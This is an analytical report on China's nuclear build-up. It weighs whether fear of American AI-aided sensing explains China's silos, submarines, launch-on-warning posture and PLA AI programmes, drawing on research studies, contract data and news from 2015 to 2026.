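Xinhua's official announcement, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), says that a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific on 6 July 2026 and that the missile landed in the intended area. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) says that it flew about 7,300 km from the South China Sea. China had never before launched a submarine missile into international waters. Navigation warnings suggest that China had also considered launching from the Bohai Sea.

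Analysts disagree about which missile was tested. A senior Taiwanese intelligence official told parliament that it was a JL-2, and Kristensen and colleagues also think so, which would make this the first test of that missile at full range. A Chinese expert quoted in the state-run *Global Times* (Guo and Liang 2026, *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*) identified it as the type shown in Beijing's September 2025 parade, which points to the JL-3. The two missiles look too similar to tell apart in the published photographs. A JL-2 would be an odd choice, because the Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s.

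Étienne Marcuz, a French missile analyst, told Naval News that China probably wanted to show that it could retaliate from its bastions. The test is good evidence that the missile works over a long distance, but poor evidence that the submarine can stay hidden until it fires. The Taiwanese official said the submarine was on the surface at the time.

### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

People have predicted transparent oceans for years. Bryan Clark, a former American submariner, argued in a study covered by Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) that low-frequency sonar, flashing lights and greater computing power were making submarines much easier to detect. The fullest scholarly case is *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University. It looks ahead to the 2050s, when submarines that enter service in the 2030s will still be at sea, and concludes that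 detection will improve faster than the means of hiding submarines.

The argument does not depend on any one invention. A submarine has to hide its noise, its disturbance of the water and its distortion of the Earth's magnetic field all at once, while a navy searching for it might need only a few weak clues combined by a computer. Navies also have to commit to submarine designs decades ahead. A writer in The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, concedes that little serious analysis expects submarines to become easy to find overnight, but thinks a "serious possibility" is enough to worry nuclear planners.

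Others expect it much sooner. Asia Times reports a forecast by the British engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that an AI system for hunting submarines could cut a target's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on how each target sounds. The 5 per cent figure therefore applies to a submarine inside a dense sensor network and is of little use for estimating the risk to one in the open ocean.

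The sceptics' best evidence is about how each sensor works. A satellite could in theory look for submarines with a laser, but it moves at about 7 km a second. Stefanick calculates that to hit a submarine ten metres wide three times as the satellite passed over, it would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts firing about 2,000 pulses a second. Cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50–80% of the time, would block the laser, and any other object ten metres wide would cause a false alarm. Radar gets through cloud but has trouble detecting slow, deep submarines. Warmer seas may also be making submarines harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that the range of acoustic detection is shrinking in most of the areas it covers.

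Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond, and Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Both contradict Stupples. Their views are easier to reconcile with the Australian report, because the 2050s lie mostly beyond Stefanick's 20 years and it is hard to predict what sensors that do not exist yet will be able to do.

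The sceptics seem to have the better case for the next decade or so. AI has improved enormously since the Pentagon cleared Stefanick's article for release in early 2024, but most of the obstacles the article describes are not software problems. AI might help engineers invent better batteries or sensors, but, as with satellites, a navy would still have to build and deploy them in large numbers. Secrecy creates more uncertainty, because writers who rely on public sources do not know what the American navy can already do, and China may not know either.

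### Submarines and launchers compared

China's submarines at sea are less exposed to AI-aided detection than its mobile launchers on the road. Satellites already collect images that software can search for launchers, but no satellite can reliably detect a deeply submerged submarine, so AI has much less data to work with. Submarines lose this advantage in port, where a satellite can count them at the pier and destroying one would also destroy its 12 missiles.

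China also has far fewer submarines. If two of its six missile submarines were at sea and ten American attack submarines divided the same 3 million square km between them, Stefanick's assumptions would give about a 38 per cent chance of finding both within 60 days. Doubling the detection range would raise that to 73 per cent. An attacker would have to find dozens of launchers to do comparable damage to the land-based force. Trailing the submarines from port, which needs no AI, is probably the greater danger for now.

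American submarines face much less risk. They are quieter, there are 14 of them, and they can hide in tens of millions of square km of open ocean. In an area ten times as large, ten hunters with the same equipment would need about ten times as long to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine, or around five years instead of six months. Erickson judges that China's ability to hunt submarines is much weaker beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. But Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the American submarine force, warned in March 2026 that China was narrowing the American "stealth margin", according to IANS's *China closing undersea gap, US warns* (2026).

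Small improvements in detection hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese submarines are noisier and have less room to operate. But a breakthrough that exposed submarines everywhere might hurt the United States more, since it keeps a larger share of its nuclear warheads at sea than China or Russia does.

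## Did fear of AI help cause China's nuclear build-up?

Fear of AI was probably not an original cause of the build-up. China seems to have settled on a much larger force by about 2016, roughly three years before its scholars began to warn that AI could expose its missiles. The fear may since have strengthened the case for continuing the build-up. An older worry about American sensors in general is a more likely cause, though analysts disagree about whether China's main motive was to ensure that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

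### Survivability, respect or coercion

Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that China has always sized its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could retaliate against Soviet cities, it stopped expanding its force and producing material for new warheads. It could barely retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. From about 2011, Chinese leaders saw the United States as their main opponent, and the old force no longer seemed good enough. In Zhang's account, they decided how large the new force would be during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, and worried most about whether their weapons could survive American counterforce strikes and get past missile defences.

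Emily Gill of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, according to Asia Times. Gill names American ISR as one of the causes, alongside missile defence and precision weapons.

Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, accepts that better American surveillance could endanger Chinese weapons but doubts that military threats were the main driver. Zhao argues that Xi expected the United States to become more hostile as China caught up with it, and believed that a more impressive arsenal would make Washington more cautious and win China respect. He cites a professor at the missile force's command college, who reported that Xi spoke in 2012 of the role of nuclear weapons in political, diplomatic and military struggles, in that order. The word order is weak evidence, but a *PLA Daily* editorial published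 after Xi visited the force in 2016 is more direct. It called the force a "trump card" for intimidating adversaries and said that a stronger one would protect China's interests more reliably.

Zhao's best argument is that China did not expand its arsenal much after Ronald Reagan announced a huge missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. It would be strange if more gradual American improvements had then led China to build three silo fields at once. One answer, from Hui Zhang's account, is that the United States was nearly an ally in 1983 and not yet the main adversary in 2002. But if so, political relations were part of the cause, even if China's aim was to make sure its arsenal could survive an attack.

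Zhao also points out that silos are a poor way to counter missile defence. China could have bought better decoys, or missiles that manoeuvre or arrive from directions that American radars do not cover well. This is evidence against missile defence as the motive for building the silos, but not against fear of a disarming strike, which Zhao concedes a large silo force might help to prevent.

Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up, and many say in private that they still do not understand its military purpose. Zhao takes this as a sign that the military case was weak. It may only show that nobody consulted them, since Zhao also describes them as increasingly sidelined. Their surprise does more to weaken the case that AI was a cause, because civilian scholars wrote much of the literature on AI and nuclear weapons. If such people did not foresee the build-up, their articles are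 weak evidence of why it happened.

Zhao's remaining argument is that a government responding to American weapons would have said so, whereas Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills. This argument has become less persuasive since 2024. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government blamed the United States for "severe threats" to strategic stability and said it was improving its forces in response. However, Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the government still did not acknowledge the build-up. In September 2026, a source directly linked to the Chinese state spoke publicly about the silo project for the first time, according to Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026). Another Croatian-language report, Večernji list's *Kina godinama šutjela o ovome, sada je prvi put progovorila*,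 more cautiously calls this an "almost" open admission.

Many American officials and analysts think China wants more than a secure second strike. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, considers it "almost certain" that China has purposes beyond defensive deterrence. Ellis expects China to use its arsenal to coerce its neighbours and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, possibly with the option of limited first use. The evidence includes the DF-26, a precise regional missile whose crews can swap nuclear and conventional warheads. The Pentagon also believes China wants low-yield warheads for strikes on military targets.

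Some officials go further and say China seeks parity with the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence of this, because even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile. The limited-war explanation is stronger, but it is much older than military AI. In the mid-1990s, the analyst James Mulvenon argued that some Chinese strategists wanted weapons for limited nuclear war, though he admitted that most of the evidence pointed to survivability as the main aim of modernisation (Carnegie Endowment, 2016).

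It is hard to tell from the weapons which of these explanations is right. A missile built to protect China's second strike can also help with coercion, because a China that is sure of its second strike can take more risks over Taiwan. The same missile will also impress foreign governments, whether or not its builders intended that.

### When did China decide?

Hui Zhang and Tong Zhao disagree about why China decided on the build-up but date the decision to nearly the same time. The table lists the steps they describe alongside developments in the AI debate.

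| Date | Nuclear policy | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Xi tells the missile force to become "powerful" | |
| 2014–2016 | China considers changes, raises the missile force to a full military service and, in Zhang's account, sets the scale of the build-up | The earliest articles in CSET's sample on AI and future weapons appear in 2016 |
| 2017–2018 | Xi says sea-based nuclear forces must "massively develop" | The Pentagon starts Project Maven, and PLA researchers publish on AI for detecting missiles |
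| 2019 | | Luo Yi and Cai Cuihong warn that AI could threaten nuclear forces |
| 2020–2021 | Silo construction begins, and Xi calls for faster work | The *PLA Daily* warns about drone swarms |

Officials with access to intelligence may have worried about AI before scholars published anything about it. But to influence a decision made in 2015 or 2016, that worry would have had to start before the United States had much military AI. Fear of better sensing in general fits the dates much better, because Chinese researchers had been writing about the danger from satellites since at least 2002.

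AI could more plausibly have influenced the later steps. In March 2021 Xi told the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence, wording that was not in the plan the Communist Party had proposed a few months earlier. By then, the first warnings about AI were two years old. Zhao attributes the change to collapsing relations with the West. The Ministry of State Security had reportedly warned leaders in 2020 that China's international environment was the worst since 1989 and that they should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. There is no comparable public evidence that AI contributed to the change.

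China's stated plans for its nuclear forces changed little as AI advanced. In November 2025 the government listed almost the same improvements as it had in 2015, from early warning to rapid response.

China's estimated warhead total rose from about 290 in 2019 to 600 in January 2025, or more than 50 a year, but by only about 20 in the following year. If fear of AI were now driving the build-up, one might also expect China to add warheads faster as AI improves. A shortage of material does not seem to explain the slowdown, since Kristensen and colleagues think China's stocks could support about 1,000 warheads. But the slowdown is only weak evidence against the AI explanation, because the totals are rough estimates, factories work to plans made years in advance, and a government worried about AI might prefer to spend on satellites or tunnels.

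The best evidence that AI later became a reason for the build-up is very recent. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review, published in November 2026, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. The fear is therefore serious now and may affect what China builds in the 2030s, but China had built the silos before most of these studies appeared.

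### Which parts of the build-up answer better sensing?

If Chinese planners expected American sensors to find their hidden launchers, they would presumably buy weapons that can retaliate without being hidden, or hide their launchers better. China has done some of both, and has also taken steps that have little to do with sensing.

| Part of the build-up | How it helps if American sensing improves | Other possible purposes |
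|---|---|---|
| About 320 silos | They do not depend on hiding, but need numbers or a fast launch | A quick and visible increase in strength |
| New mobile missiles | The United States has more launchers to find | Carrying several warheads each |
| Submarines with longer-range missiles | The United States has to search the sea as well as the land | The status of a complete nuclear force |
| Early warning satellites and radars | China could fire weapons that the United States has already located | Missile defence |
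| DF-26 missiles and low-yield warheads | Very little | Regional war, or threats of limited nuclear use |

Fear of AI does not explain the mobile missiles well. Mobile launchers survive by hiding, so a country that expected them to be found would have little reason to keep buying them. China also began developing the mobile DF-41 in the 1990s, long before the debate about AI. But a larger mobile force would make sense if planners expected sensing to improve somewhat, so that an attack would destroy a larger share of the launchers but not all of them.

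Submarines spread the risk, because a breakthrough in tracking vehicles by satellite would not expose a boat under water. The fleet also has a political use. Global Times' *The stronger China's strategic nuclear forces are* (2026), a commentary on the July 2026 submarine test, presents the launch as showing China's determination to protect its sovereignty and as a guarantee of regional peace. That is close to what Zhao would expect, though a state newspaper would probably celebrate the test in these terms whatever the test's purpose.

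The construction around the Hami silo field, in the north-western region of Xinjiang, is easier to explain by fear of attack. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa report in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* that more than 80 concrete pads in the desert are connected to two octagonal bases China has built over the past six years. Analysts who examined the satellite images for Reuters think the pads could hold air-defence batteries, electronic warfare equipment or mobile missile launchers. The buried conduits between the pads and the bases may contain fibre-optic cables, which would let crews receive orders without radio signals that American satellites could pick up. That would be a direct response to better sensing. Air defences would help against the drones and conventional missiles that Chinese authors fear. But the analysts do not know which weapons China will put there,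 and a launcher on a concrete pad in open desert is easier to see than one in a wooded valley.

### Why build silos that anyone can find?

The silos are the largest and most puzzling part of the build-up. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* notes that Chinese leaders long considered their older silo-based missiles vulnerable. The new fields are no better hidden. A model of an American attack in CSIS's paper on the hunt for mobile missiles suggests that none of the missiles now in silos would survive, and that only two or three would survive even if China filled the new fields and kept warheads on every missile.

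The silos might still protect the rest of the force by using up American warheads. If the United States aimed two at each of the 320 silos, to allow for failures, it would need 640. It has about 1,770 deployed, and if it kept half for Russia, it would have about 245 left for everything else in China. By Li Bin's figures, the mobile intercontinental launchers alone would take at least 264. American commanders could load more warheads from storage, but that takes time. CSIS says American cruise missiles lack the range to reach the silo fields, so conventional weapons could not easily make up the shortfall.

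AI barely affects this calculation, since the attacker already knows where the silos are. That makes silos a sensible choice for a government that has lost some confidence in hiding its missiles, whether because of AI or older kinds of surveillance.

China could also hide a small number of missiles among many empty silos. If 100 of the 320 silos held missiles and the United States could not tell which, it would have to attack them all. With only 320 warheads available, it could aim two at each of half the silos, leaving about 50 missiles untargeted. If it knew which silos were loaded, it could attack all 100 missiles with 200 warheads. AI could help identify the loaded silos, because software could monitor the fields for months and pick out the convoys that deliver missiles. The Pentagon already says that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos, so it believes it can detect at least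 some of what goes into them.

This looks more like a temporary advantage than the purpose of the silos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has made 150 warheads for the silo-based DF-31B, around half the number it will eventually assign to the missile. A total of around 300 warheads for 320 silos implies that China intends to fill nearly all of them.

The remaining explanation is that China plans to fire the missiles before American warheads arrive, which is called an early warning counterstrike. CSIS argues that the silos would add little to China's second strike without this option. According to Liang, China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, and the Pentagon reported a similar test in September 2023. The Heritage Foundation repeats a Pentagon assessment that China very likely intends the loaded silos for early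 warning counterstrikes.

Launch on warning explains the silos better than the alternatives, but China does not seem ready for it in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and that Xi's purges of missile force commanders make it unlikely that he would hand the warheads over in normal circumstances. Crews could fit the warheads in a crisis, but a surprise attack would probably catch the silo missiles unarmed and many of the mobile launchers still in their garrisons.

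AI was not the original reason for the posture, since Chinese strategists were already debating launch on warning when Cunningham and Fravel (2015) summarised their research. The posture does not prove a defensive purpose either. Ellis thinks the silos may indicate an interest in striking first as well as in launching on warning, because both require missiles that can fire quickly.

### The risk of launching on warning

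Launching on warning would let China retaliate even if AI had found all its launchers. Suppose an attack would destroy 98 of 100 loaded silos. If China waited, it would have two missiles left. If it had an even chance of firing all 100 in time, it could expect to fire 51 on average. An American president could not rely on a disarming strike against such a force, however good the intelligence was.

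The protection depends on officials acting within minutes. If an alert takes up to four minutes and a submarine-launched missile arrives after 14, they have about ten minutes to check the warning, reach Xi, get a decision and fire. They would have longer against a missile launched from the United States, which takes about half an hour to arrive. Stanciuc quotes two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science who think AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A faster American decision could deprive China of earlier signs that an attack was coming, and so leave it more dependent on the warning system, though the missiles' flight time would stay the same.

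A false alarm could then start a nuclear war. The United States guards against this by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each produced one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. A country that relied on an alarm from either would face two false alarms a year. If it required both, and the causes were unrelated, the false alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. But if one in a hundred false satellite alarms had a cause that also set off the radars, the two would overlap about once a century.

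China has both kinds of sensor, but according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), it probably does not require each kind to confirm an attack separately. PLA researchers are interested in merging the sensor data into a single assessment, partly with AI. This is faster but can make it hard to tell whether two sensors agreed. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* stresses rapid response and has very little on false alarms. More recently, the PLA's National Defense University praised a missile force research director for removing security measures that slowed command.

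This evidence is indirect, and Richter and Tom admit that outsiders cannot know China's launch rules with much confidence, though they think it unlikely that China has an automatic retaliation system. Some Chinese authors understand the danger of false alarms. A 2021 *PLA Daily* article cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, warned that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces.

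Launching on warning also does little about two of the dangers that Chinese authors link to AI. Stealth aircraft and cruise missiles give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites might not detect a conventional attack on the launchers in time. A cyberattack on the warning network could stop China from firing or, worse, show it an attack that was not happening. China would rely less on hidden launchers and more on its satellites, radars and communications. CSIS counted only three early warning satellites in orbit.

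## Does the fear explain the Chinese military's own AI programmes?

The fear probably explains only a small part of the Chinese military's AI programmes. Most of the PLA's public AI work is for conventional military tasks, such as finding ships, coordinating drones and helping commanders decide faster. The fear better explains work on early warning and secure communications, but China has good reason to keep that work secret, so outsiders cannot tell how large it is.

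The PLA calls its effort to rebuild its forces and methods around AI "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), traces the term to three stages of modernisation that Xi Jinping set out in 2020. The PLA first acquires modern weapons, then connects them with data networks, and finally uses AI to handle the data and automate some decisions.

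### Defence, ambition or both

On the defensive reading, the PLA's AI programmes are mainly a response to threats to China. A country whose retaliation depends on hiding about 130 launchers and six submarines has to understand any technology that might find them. Even Chinese research on spotting vehicles in satellite images could help China hide its own, because designing camouflage to fool software requires knowing what the software can recognise. China also can't wait for proof of the danger, because new warning satellites and communications take years to build and the United States would keep an ability to track launchers secret. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao come close to this view when they recommend AI for early warning and command.

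Some PLA authors do write about AI as a danger to China. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene in other regions, according to Wang and colleagues. The warning is plainly about the United States, but it concerns American intervention in general and has no particular connection to nuclear missiles.

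The rival explanation is that the PLA wants AI to win wars, and would want it even if American sensors could not find a single Chinese missile. PLA authors often write about AI this way. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the same university, wrote in 2025 that intelligentization should open "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) found military theorists who saw a rare chance for "leapfrog development", including one who expected *Star Wars* to become real. Yuan describes a similar hope of "overtaking on a curve". In motor racing, a driver who cannot pass on the straight may pass on a bend, and these analysts think a change of technology gives a weaker military the same opportunity. If wars depend more on software and cheap drones, the American lead in aircraft carriers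 and stealth bombers matters less.

This language is good evidence of ambition but poor evidence about any one programme. Bassler and Noon call the writings "not authoritative". Fear might also lead a weaker country to try to overtake a stronger one. But a government that cared only about retaliation would not need to match or surpass the American military by mid-century, which is the PLA's most ambitious goal.

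A third possibility is that different parts of the PLA want AI for different reasons. Officers responsible for nuclear missiles may worry about satellites, while the navy thinks about Taiwan. Yuan's account fits this possibility because it includes both the fear for the second strike and the hope of overtaking the United States, without treating either as the cause of the other. This third explanation is probably right, but almost any discovery about Chinese AI would be consistent with it. To make it useful, analysts would have to identify the programmes that China would shrink or drop if it stopped worrying about its second strike.

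### What each motive predicts

If the PLA mainly wanted to protect its ability to retaliate, it would use AI to disguise launchers, build more convincing decoys, detect an attack early, keep orders moving through a damaged network and get warheads past interceptors. If it had wider ambitions, it would spend on finding conventional targets, controlling drone swarms, running joint operations and hunting foreign submarines.

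A simple count of AI projects would still be misleading, because nuclear forces are a small part of the PLA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they account for 5 per cent of everything the PLA does. If 15 per cent of its AI projects were nuclear, that would be a sign of special concern, even though the other 85 per cent were conventional. A useful comparison would set the nuclear share of AI work against the nuclear share of the PLA's other work, but no public source gives either number.

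### What PLA researchers study

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals, the *PLA Daily* and other news media. The research was overwhelmingly about kill chains, with logistics a distant second. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, like the five steps an attacker would need to destroy a mobile launcher. PLA researchers wrote about recognising groups of aircraft, tracking ships, planning missile trajectories and guessing whether an approaching drone was there to attack or only to observe.

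The researchers were particularly interested in drone swarms, and worked on how drones should choose routes, keep formation and divide targets among themselves. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. But Wang and colleagues found no concrete evidence that PLA units were already using AI to speed up decisions in combat or to make groups of machines fight together.

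Some of the research would also help a country under attack. The articles cover ways to recognise radar jamming, detect malicious code and limit the damage when communications fail. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University worried that an enemy would strike computing centres or the power plants that supply them. Such research could protect nuclear forces, but it would be just as useful to an air-defence brigade.

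More surprisingly, these authors wrote little about the risk that AI could cause a war to escalate. CSET found almost the reverse in articles published from 2016 to 2020. The PLA may have lost interest, but the difference more likely comes from the choice of journals. CSET read articles about future weapons and strategy, while Wang and colleagues read mostly engineering journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. Someone writing there about a better way to detect small objects has no reason to discuss nuclear war. The choice of engineering journals also makes kill chains likely to be the dominant topic.

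Wang and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that the PLA discusses such subjects only in classified or internal journals, or leaves them to civilians. Whatever the reason, the people who warn about AI in public seem to be mostly different from the people who build it. This weakens the claim that the warnings led to the military's AI programmes, though senior officers may read work by both groups.

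A more recent sample looks similar. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could help choose targets after losing contact with its operator. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran target-recognition software in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

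The sample is bound to include many papers about drones, because distillation is a way of fitting a model into a small machine. A nuclear command centre has room for large computers, so it needs distillation less. One paper used distillation for secrecy instead. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wanted software that could work with sensitive military code, but did not trust outside models with classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise some code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that runs entirely inside military networks. A missile force could use the same method, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

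Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, adds two cases, both summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. In one, a Chinese defence researcher used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write roughly 16 pieces of software for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. At one point, the software's default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan, including Patriot missile batteries, air bases and a command bunker. In the other, someone whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer used Claude to design the controls for a weapon that intercepts torpedoes.

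Fear for China's missiles does not easily explain the Taiwan software. The anti-torpedo weapon is more defensive, although it would also protect ships taking part in an invasion. Two cases cannot show what is typical, especially since anyone working on China's nuclear forces would have good reason not to ask an American chatbot for help.

### What the PLA tries to buy

Contracts are better evidence of the military's priorities than articles, because the military has to pay for them. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, examined PLA contracts, and Yuan cites it as one of the sources for a list of Chinese priorities. The list includes autonomous vehicles, ISR, electronic warfare, maintenance and logistics, training, command, and target recognition, but has no nuclear category.

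CSET later assembled much larger collections. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a stated value were worth $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is a small fraction of the cost of an early warning satellite. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. Even if it spent only $250 billion a year, these contracts would make up about a tenth of 1 per cent of its military spending over the two years. The number of awards did rise, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

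*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA uses these requests to describe what it wants and invite companies to bid. Many were for software to recognise targets, combine data from different sensors and advise commanders. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 320 km. Others wanted to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to make fake videos.

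Some requests fit the defensive reading better. The PLA asked for tools to find hidden backdoors in its networks, counteract jamming and test whether its encryption could withstand a quantum computer. It also wanted to predict the orbits of satellites and work out what each one could do. If a launcher crew knows when a radar satellite will pass and how much it can see, the crew can stay in a tunnel until the satellite has gone. This may be the closest thing in the collection to protecting hidden missiles. But accurate orbits also help a weapon hit the satellite, and Probasco and colleagues treat several of these requests as possible evidence of targeting. They also admit that some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics, not AI.

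The table compares the four main samples. None of them is a random sample of Chinese military AI.

| Study | Sample | Main subject | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 contract awards, 2023–24 | Which organisations supply AI to the PLA | Classified contracts and some from early 2023 |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests, 2023–24 | Sensing, targeting, command, networks and information warfare | Classified requests, and whether any product worked |
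| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | Kill chains, then logistics | Internal journals and work from before 2024 |
| AsiaOne (Reuters review) | More than 80 papers and patents | Small models trained on the output of larger ones | AI that researchers built in other ways |

These sources can't show what share of the PLA's AI work the fear explains. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by purpose, because many were vague or had several purposes. They also left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites for later studies. They found no requests for major weapons. The PLA published these requests partly to attract companies that had never worked for it, so it is unlikely to have used them to order decoys for nuclear missiles.

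The contracts also suggest motives that have little to do with fear or ambition. The PLA has long complained that its officers struggle to assess a situation or make decisions on their own, and Probasco and colleagues think this makes decision-support software especially attractive to it. Some of the PLA's AI projects also probably exist because a company had a product to sell and a unit had money to try it. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two of the contracts McFaul and colleagues studied, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these companies were founded after 2010. Private firms also won most of the PLA's contracts for tools based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

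### Hunting American submarines

The PLA's interest in finding submarines is one of the clearest patterns in its requests. It asked for AI that would recognise submarines by their sound, aim torpedoes more accurately and make three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wanted a great deal of data about the sea, including background noise, salt content and temperature at different depths. Sound bends as it passes between warm and cold water, so a navy needs this data to work out where its sensors can detect a submarine.

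American attack submarines could follow Chinese missile submarines out of port and sink them, and they could also sink Chinese ships in a war over Taiwan. American missile submarines carry a large part of the United States' own second strike. The defensive reading explains well why China would want a sensor off Hainan that detects attack submarines, since it helps protect China's ability to retaliate. The same sensor in the Taiwan Strait would help protect an invasion fleet. Probasco and colleagues emphasise Taiwan and see the requests as an attempt to counter the American advantage under water.

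The location of the sensors is therefore better evidence of motive than the software. China's missile submarines patrol in home waters, so sensors there would do the most to protect them. But according to a recent study quoted by Yuan, China has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, "with the goal of eventually tracking US submarines around the globe". In one of its requests, the PLA asked for a "global" system to analyse underwater conditions using satellite measurements of sea-surface height and temperature.

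Worldwide tracking goes well beyond what China needs to guard its own submarines. It would give earlier notice of attack submarines coming from Hawaii or Guam, but its main effect would be to put American missile submarines at risk. A defensive motive does not easily explain this, unless China thinks threatening the American second strike is the best way to protect its own.

China is still a long way from achieving these ambitions. The obstacles to searching the open ocean that Stefanick describes apply to China as much as to the United States. A global map of underwater conditions also has uses besides hunting submarines. Oceanographers and fishing fleets use similar data, and a Chinese submarine captain could use the map to find places where sound does not carry.

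### AI in China's nuclear command

AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be some of the best evidence for the defensive reading. A country that expects to strike second has to detect the attack, reach its leaders, choose a response and get orders to its surviving forces. AI might help at each stage. It could distinguish a missile's exhaust from a forest fire or sunlight on a cloud, and predict where the missile would land. After an attack, it could find a working route for orders through a damaged network, or divide the targets among the remaining missiles.

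There is little public evidence that China is doing this. Yuan lists early warning and command among the uses of AI that interest China for both conventional and nuclear forces, and cites a 2022 article by Han Hongtao on possible applications in nuclear combat systems. Richter and Tom found that PLA researchers are interested in merging satellite and radar data. Even deep interest does not show that a programme exists, and none of these sources identifies a contract or a working system. The large CSET and RAND studies do not provide this evidence either, because neither treats nuclear command as a separate subject.

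Even a confirmed programme would not prove that China's aims were purely defensive. A government planning to attack Taiwan would also want secure nuclear forces, so that the United States could not frighten it into stopping. Still, a country worried about a disarming strike needs AI for nuclear warning and command much more than other countries do.

Software that merges all of China's warning data could also be dangerous, whatever the motive for building it. Yuan mentions three things that affect whether AI makes nuclear use more likely: how much control people keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The merging software could easily become a single point of failure, because one error could hide a real attack or raise a false alarm.

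### Would the PLA want AI anyway?

Even if Chinese strategists sincerely fear American AI, that fear need not have caused any particular Chinese programme. The government's 2017 AI plan listed military uses before most of the warnings about China's nuclear forces appeared, which suggests that the fear did not start the PLA's interest in AI. It could have added money or urgency later, but the PLA was already committed.

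Wang and colleagues found that the PLA's priorities in AI "do not differ markedly" from those of other militaries. They thought China was unusual in believing that it had a historic chance to leap ahead, and in its confidence about making humanoid robots. Probasco and colleagues compare the PLA's decision-support projects with America's Maven, Israel's Lavender and Ukraine's Delta. Ukraine uses software to find targets even though it has no nuclear missiles to hide, so a Chinese programme of this kind needs no nuclear explanation.

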